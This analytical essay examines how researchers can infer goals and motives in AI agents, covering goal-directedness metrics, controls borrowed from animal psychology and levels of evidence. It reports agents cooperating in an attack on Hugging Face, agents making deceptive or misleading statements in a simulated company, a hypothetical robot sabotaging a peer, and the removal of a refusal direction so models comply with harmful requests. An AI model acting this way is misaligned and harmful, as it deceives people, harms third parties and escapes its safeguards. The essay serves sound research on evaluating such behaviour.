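In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI models cooperated in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the attack independently. Cassel and colleagues quote its findings that agents joined out of "a general inclination to help their peers" and that some gave up their own task scores to test techniques for the benefit of others.

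Calling this a sacrifice assumes that the score mattered to the agent. Evaluators record a score whether or not the agent acts to raise it. Researchers could check whether the same agents normally give up time or resources to protect their scores. If they don't, the agents that lost points while helping a peer gave up nothing they were pursuing.

Even if the score did matter, several explanations fit. The agents may have complied with persistent requests from their peers, or reproduced patterns of teamwork and loyalty from human text. Developers may have trained them on a reward shared with other agents. Cassel and colleagues also discuss the possibility that the agents cared about each other's welfare, or that they had a broader sense of self, in which each agent treated the whole group as "itself". More than one of these explanations could apply.

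| Explanation | Evidence that would favour it |
|---|---|
| Compliance under pressure | Helping stops when peers no longer ask for it, and the agents also comply with requests that benefit nobody |
| Patterns from human text | Helping depends on words such as "team" or "peer", and appears in the model before any training in groups |
| Training on a shared reward | Training records show such a reward, and helping increases after that stage of training |
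| Regard for others' welfare | Agents help a peer even when this does nothing for the group's task, and help more when the peer would otherwise be worse off |
| A broader self | Agents give up points for members of their group but not for similar agents outside it |

Training on a shared reward is the easiest explanation for an apparent sacrifice for a developer to check, because it leaves records. Suppose ten agents each receive the group's average score as their reward. If one agent gives up a point and each of the other nine gains 0.2, the total rises by 0.8 and the average by 0.08. Training would favour this choice because it raises the agent's reward, even though it lowers the agent's own score and looks like a sacrifice in the evaluation. The shared-reward agents in Melting Pot learned under a rule of this kind.

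It is harder to tell whether an agent is complying with a request or following patterns learned from human text, because a peer's request is itself text. Researchers could replay the same moment twice, first with the request removed but the friendly language left in, and then with a plain request in neutral language. The agents' explanations would be weaker evidence, since written reasoning can leave out what caused a choice.

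Claude and Gemini favoured their own family, which could reflect either regard for others or a sense of self that includes the family. People also care more about relatives than about strangers without taking their relatives to be themselves. A more useful comparison would keep the model the same and change only the group, for instance by placing identical copies on two teams with opposed tasks. An agent that treated its team as itself should give up points only for copies on its own team, while one that cared about other agents' welfare should sometimes also help a struggling copy on the other team, even if its own team lost points as a result.

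## Measuring motives and the evidence each claim needs

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we are justified in attributing a goal to a system when this helps us predict its behaviour, whatever the system is made of. Someone playing against a chess program could in principle predict its next move by tracing the electronics or reading the code, but it is far easier to assume that the program wants to win, knows the rules and will pick a good move. Dennett called this approach the intentional stance.

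This leaves open how much better the predictions have to be, and what to compare them with. Two research groups have tried to answer these questions with numbers.

### Agents, devices and a mouse

In *Agents and Devices* (2018), Laurent Orseau and colleagues compare two descriptions of a system. A device follows a direct rule from inputs to outputs, while an agent acts to achieve a goal. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each description after an observer has watched the system:

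P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) · P(agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) · P(agent) + P(behaviour | device) · P(device)]

This method gives simpler goals a higher starting probability (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024, *Measuring Goal-Directedness*). It also assumes that an agent usually takes the best action for its goal but sometimes acts at random.

Suppose a mouse can go left or right, and cheese appears on a random side. An agent that wants the cheese and acts at random 20 percent of the time will reach it in 90 percent of trials. A device that ignores the cheese will reach it in 50 percent. If both descriptions are equally likely at first and the mouse finds the cheese five times in a row, the probability that it is an agent rises to 95 percent. But a device that always turns towards the stronger smell would find the cheese every time, which fits the five trials even better,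 so this probability depends on which devices the observer considers.

MacDermott and colleagues instead compare a goal with random choice. They express the goal as a utility function *U*, which gives each outcome a score, and build a range of model policies that pursue it more or less consistently. Each model reaches a certain average score and is otherwise as random as possible, which keeps other assumptions to a minimum. For a single decision, the models have the form

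π_β(*d* | *s*) = exp(β · *U*(*d*, *s*)) / Σ exp(β · *U*(*d*′, *s*)), summed over all options *d*′,

where *s* is what the system observes and *d* is its decision. At β = 0 every option is equally likely, and a higher β favours the better options more strongly. The measure, called maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG, is

MEG(π) = max over β of E [ Σ ( log π_β(*d* | *s*) − log(1/*n*) ) ].

Here π is the observed policy, *n* is the number of options, and the sum covers all the policy's decisions. The first term increases as the model predicts the behaviour better, and the second subtracts the score a random guess would get.

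Let *U* be 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't, and suppose the mouse goes to the cheese 80 percent of the time. The best β is log 2, because the model then predicts a move to the cheese with probability 2 / (2 + 0.5) = 0.8. The average log probability is 0.8 · log 0.8 + 0.2 · log 0.2 = −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a random guess, so MEG is 0.19. The same calculation for other mice, and for the goal of reaching the left-hand square, gives these scores:

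| The mouse's behaviour | Goal: cheese | Goal: left-hand square |
|---|---|---|
| Always goes to the cheese | 0.69 | 0 |
| Goes to the cheese 80 percent of the time | 0.19 | 0 |
| Always goes left | 0 | 0.69 |
| Always avoids the cheese | 0.69 | 0 |

Consistently avoiding the cheese is no more likely to be an accident than consistently finding it, which explains the odd-looking last row. MacDermott and colleagues note that a minus sign could mark avoidance. If the cheese had always been on the left, the mouse that always goes left would score 0.69 for both goals, because the measure can't distinguish goals that lead to the same behaviour in every test situation. The CoinRun agent's training levels had the same problem.

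The score measures evidence rather than strength of desire. Over ten choices, the 80 percent mouse scores 1.93, or typical odds of about 7 to 1 in favour of the goal over random choice. For the mouse that never misses, the odds are about 1,000 to 1. In a small grid world, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target from one square to four and measured agents that played perfectly. The score for the true reward fell as the target grew, because reaching a larger target is weaker evidence that an agent was trying to reach it.

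Researchers also have to choose which outcomes *U* can score. If *U* can reward any sequence of actions, every deterministic policy counts as maximally goal-directed, because its goal could be to do exactly what it did. MacDermott and colleagues therefore see little use in measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes.

The comparison with random choice is a weakness that gets less discussion. A mouse that follows the rule "turn towards the smell" also scores 0.69. A high score shows that the goal predicts behaviour better than chance does, but not that it predicts better than a simple rule does. Dennett's criterion seems to require a comparison with simple rules too, and Orseau's method is at least an attempt at one.

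### Two mice

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that such scores measure only how well a system fits the formal model a researcher chose, not an objective property of the system.

One of their reasons is that researchers can always describe a goal in finer detail. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece, any cheese or any food, and may want it now or later. Changing the cheese can rule out some of these possibilities, but only the ones somebody thought to test. This is true, but most claims need only limited detail. Someone who wants to know whether two mice will fight over food doesn't need to know which cheese they prefer.

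Their point about several agents acting at once matters more for multi-agent games. In their example, two mice can smell the cheese and observe each other's decisions, and they decide simultaneously. Each decision then depends on the other, so the causal diagram contains a loop and the standard calculation doesn't work. Game theorists have methods for such cases, but the computation required grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. The behaviour is also harder to interpret, because a mouse that walks away from the cheese may be bluffing or may have a poor sense of smell, and the other mouse's best move depends on which it is.

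The loop comes partly from how Rajcic and Søgaard set up the example. In a Markov game, agents that move at the same time see each other's moves one step later, so a diagram that shows each step separately has no loop. Researchers can also freeze the other players' policies and treat them as part of the environment, as Melting Pot does with its background players. MEG then works, but the score holds only for those partners. A pricing algorithm could seem strongly directed at high prices when paired with the rival it trained with, and hardly at all when paired with an unfamiliar one. This supports a weaker conclusion than Rajcic and Søgaard's, which is that the score describes an agent together with its partners but should be the same whenever the measurement is repeated with the same partners and model.

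Rajcic and Søgaard are also sceptical about finding goals inside networks. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and a probe couldn't tell from the weights which task a network had learned. This is weak evidence about agents, because the probe read raw weights instead of activity during a task, and a network that only classifies points has no outcome to steer towards.

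### Checking moves against a decoded map

An agent that walks away from its target may have another goal, or it may be wrong about where the target is. According to Rajcic and Søgaard, one behavioural approach is to measure an agent's abilities first, then compare what it does with the best it could do given those abilities. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead used probes to estimate what the agent took its surroundings to be.

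Arghal and colleagues tested the language model GPT-OSS-20B as an agent that had to reach a goal square on grids 7 to 15 squares wide, which it received as text. Its moves were less accurate on larger and more crowded grids, but rotating or mirroring a grid made no significant difference, which suggests that it responded to the task rather than to a particular layout. However, in mazes with a key but no door, it collected the useless key in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its mistaken moves went towards the key. They suggest that the model had learned from its training text to associate keys with progress in games.

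Arghal and colleagues then trained a probe to read the contents of every square from the model's activity, which gave a rough map of where the model placed itself and the goal. On average, 57.9 percent of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid were correct on the decoded map. They conclude that many failures came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

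That figure needs a baseline, because on an open grid two of the four moves often lead towards the goal. Some mistakes would look correct even on a wrong map chosen at random. Checking the moves against maps decoded from unrelated moments would show how many. Overall, 82.5 percent of moves were correct on the decoded map and about 87 percent on the real grid, so the decoded map predicts the agent's moves slightly worse. Arghal and colleagues got better agreement by allowing several possible positions for the agent and the goal, but this also makes it easier for a move to count as correct.

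Attempts to change the agent's behaviour by editing its internal activity had limited success. Edits to a single layer, at the points in the text where the probes had read the map, had no effect. Edits worked only when they covered all layers at once and were made at certain other points. The study therefore leaves open whether the agent chooses its moves using the information the probes found.

### What animal research learned

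Psychologists who study animals have long had to infer mental abilities from behaviour. In 1894, C. Lloyd Morgan proposed a rule, now known as Morgan's canon, that researchers shouldn't explain an action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one is enough.

The best-known case for such caution is Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin that seemed to answer sums by tapping a hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst reported tests in which the questioner didn't know the answer or Hans couldn't see the questioner. Hans mostly failed these tests. He had been reacting to small, unconscious movements that people made when he reached the right number. Nobody had cheated, and repeating the original demonstrations would only have added to the apparent evidence that he could do arithmetic.

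In the 1970s, several teams taught signs to apes and reported that the animals could form sentences. Herbert Terrace, who led one of these projects, studied video recordings of his chimpanzee, Nim, and found that many of the signs imitated what the teacher had just signed. Summerfield and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, compare this period with recent research on scheming by AI systems. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, summarise the shared faults as attributing too many human traits, relying on anecdotes and describing behaviour in mental terms without justification.

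Animal researchers also developed a test that separates goals from habits. A rat learns to press a lever for food. Away from the lever, the researchers make the food unattractive by pairing it with illness. They then return the rat to the lever but deliver no food. A rat that presses less is taking the food's new value into account, while one that presses as before is acting from habit. Rajcic and Søgaard cite Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson, who argue that only strict laboratory tests can show whether an animal acts intentionally, so the fact that it approaches food isn't enough evidence.

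Most of these controls carry over to trained agents, though some need changes.

| Control | What it guards against | Use with trained agents |
|---|---|---|
| Questioners who don't know the answer | Unintended cues | Remove hints from the prompt, and don't tell scorers which condition they are scoring |
| Unfamiliar problems | Memorised answers | Easy when researchers generate the training levels, but hard when a model's training text is secret |
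| A record of every trial | Selected anecdotes | Easier than with animals, because software can log every run |
| A change in the outcome's value | Mistaking habit for a goal | Possible only if the agent can learn about the change without being retrained |

The agents in Gathering had no input showing what an apple was worth. If apples became worthless, a policy that was no longer being trained would keep collecting them, so by the rat test its behaviour is a habit. This matches Leibo and colleagues' own description. Researchers can give a language model new payoffs in the prompt, but most of the models in Huynh's climate game barely responded to such a change.

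The scorers in AI studies can also introduce errors, because they are often language models themselves. Gupta and colleagues took one set of answers from models trained on a narrow task and scored it under several reasonable settings. The share counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7 to 12.9 percent. They also found that probes other researchers had built to detect deception often gave false alarms on honest text, such as obvious sarcasm or an actor rehearsing a deceptive line.

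Morgan's canon is harder to apply to neural networks because it assumes a scale from lower to higher faculties, and nobody has an agreed one for networks. Reciting a textbook answer may or may not be simpler for a language model than calculating a payoff. The canon is still a good reason to test the simpler explanation, but it doesn't show that the simpler explanation is true.

### Three levels of evidence

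Gupta and colleagues sort claims about human-like failures in AI systems into three types. Behavioural claims are about what a system does, functional claims are about what effect this has, and causal-mechanistic claims are about why it happens.

In a hypothetical warehouse, two delivery robots, A and B, share one charger. Each learned through reinforcement learning that rewarded its own deliveries. The staff notice that A often sits at the charger with a full battery while B is running low, and say A is sabotaging B.

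At the behavioural level, researchers first need a definition that anyone could apply, such as "A occupies the charger with its battery above 95 percent". They then count how often this happens over many training runs, warehouse layouts and workloads, and report the uncertainty. If people or language models do the counting, the researchers also check that different scorers agree. Suppose A blocks the charger 30 percent of the time when B's battery is low and 10 percent of the time when B's battery is full. The researchers can say that A blocks the charger more often when B needs it, but calling this "sabotage" would also make a claim about why A does it.

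A functional claim would be that the blocking reduces B's deliveries. To test it, researchers could replay the same shifts but make A leave the charger once its battery is full. If B's deliveries rise from 31 to 40 an hour, the blocking was reducing them. The effect should hold across realistic layouts and with other robots in B's place. If the claim is about an effect on people, such as a message misleading them, Gupta and colleagues say researchers should usually check with people and not only with a language model as judge.

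The causal claim requires tests of rival explanations. B's battery may tend to run low late in the shift, when there are few orders and A waits at the charger because it has little else to do. Researchers could keep the orders fixed and change only B's battery level. If A's behaviour stays the same, the quiet period is the better explanation. If A responds to the battery level, the reason may be that it gets more parcels when B can't work. Giving the robots separate parcels would remove that advantage. If A still blocked the charger, as the key collector went on collecting keys, that would suggest that it now steers towards keeping B off the charger.

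Researchers could also search A's network for activity that tracks B's battery level, overwrite it, and see whether the blocking stops. They would need to compare the result with that of a random edit of the same size and confirm that A still delivers parcels normally. Gupta and colleagues cite a real example from language models. Arditi and colleagues found a direction in the activity of several models that controls refusals, and removing it made the models stop refusing harmful requests while hardly changing their general abilities.

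Besides the network's internal activity, Gupta and colleagues count a training signal or a condition in the prompt as a possible cause, provided researchers intervene on it and test alternatives. Forcing a pricing algorithm to cut its price is one such intervention.

Researchers can work on the three levels in any order. They could find out what triggers A's blocking before they know whether it reduces B's deliveries. Different decisions also need different evidence. Gupta and colleagues suggest that behavioural evidence can be enough to justify monitoring a system, while evidence of harmful effects strengthens the case for restricting its use. They want causal evidence when a safety argument has to hold in new conditions.

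They also discuss the objection that companies have used demands for stronger evidence to delay rules on tobacco and fossil fuels. They answer that it can be right to act on uncertain evidence, but wrong to describe it as settled. For example, the warehouse can buy a second charger without first proving why A blocks the existing one.

### The dispute over mental vocabulary

In *Trilemma*, Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi (2026) use Dennett's reasoning to defend describing AI agents in human-like terms. They argue that an observer can predict the second half of a run much better after working out from the first half what an agent is trying to achieve. They make no claim about whether agents have the mental states that these terms describe in people.

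Predicting the second half of a run from the first is a fairly easy test to pass, because the rule "the agent will keep defending whatever it first asked for" might predict it just as well. One of their experiments provides better evidence. In it, language-model agents assign work in a simulated company on behalf of its employees. Alice's agent learns from private messages that she wants to avoid working with Bob, who has harassed colleagues. A colleague, George, then asks for Alice's help at 4 pm, and Bob proposes the same time for the first meeting of a joint project. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the model, Alice's agent presented the appointment with George as fixed and gave it as a reason not to join Bob's project in 8 of 10 runs. In a control version, where Alice had no wish to avoid Bob, her agent usually asked George to reschedule. Assuming that the agent is trying to keep Alice away from Bob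 therefore predicts how it treats an otherwise unrelated appointment.

Describing a model as generally deceptive predicts much less. In the study's main experiment, 11 of 20 GPT-5.6 Sol agents made no deceptive statement, while every Kimi K3 agent made a false or misleading one. Yet Kimi K3 agents rarely used the appointment with George as an excuse. The appointment version had stricter confidentiality instructions, which may explain part of the change in GPT-5.6 Sol's behaviour. By Taraz and colleagues' standard, it is useful to describe these agents as trying to avoid Bob, but so far not to describe the models as deceptive.

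Some critics reject all mental terms for language models. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) examines two of their strategies. One is to infer that a model never had an ability because it fails when the task changes slightly, but such failures can have other causes. Language models have struggled to count the letters in "strawberry" partly because they receive text in chunks instead of single letters. People make odd mistakes too. Many answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although the ark was Noah's.

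The other strategy is to say that a model is only predicting the next word or multiplying matrices. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that this refutes a mental explanation only if the two explanations compete and the mechanical one is better. An account of someone's brain cells doesn't usually refute the claim that the person wanted a drink. "It predicts the next word" is simpler than an explanation in terms of beliefs, but it fits anything a model might write, so it doesn't help predict what the model will write next. They argue that simplicity should decide between two explanations only when the two are otherwise equally good.

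A more specific mechanical explanation can still be better than a mental one. In the pricing experiments, incomplete exploration fits the profitable longer deviations better than deterrence does. This is a reason to reject "deterrence" for most of those firms, but not to reject mental terms for every program.

Grzankowski and colleagues favour a cautious position they call modest inflationism. They accept talk of beliefs and desires in a thin sense, as internal states that represent something and play the usual part in producing action, but advise more caution about consciousness. They grant that this thin account may be incomplete for human beliefs, but argue that it picks out a real, simpler kind of mental state. They also treat people's readiness to describe language models in mental terms as some evidence for doing so, though science can overturn it. This last argument is weak for agents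 in games, given how readily journalists found greed in Gathering.

Even in the thin sense, a claim about motives needs experimental evidence. To say that robot A wants B off the charger, researchers would need to find a state in A's network that represents B's access to the charger and show that it causes the blocking. "Spite" could also have a thin meaning, such as a readiness to give up deliveries to harm B, and the warehouse tests could be extended to look for that. Those tests couldn't show whether A feels anything when B's battery runs out.
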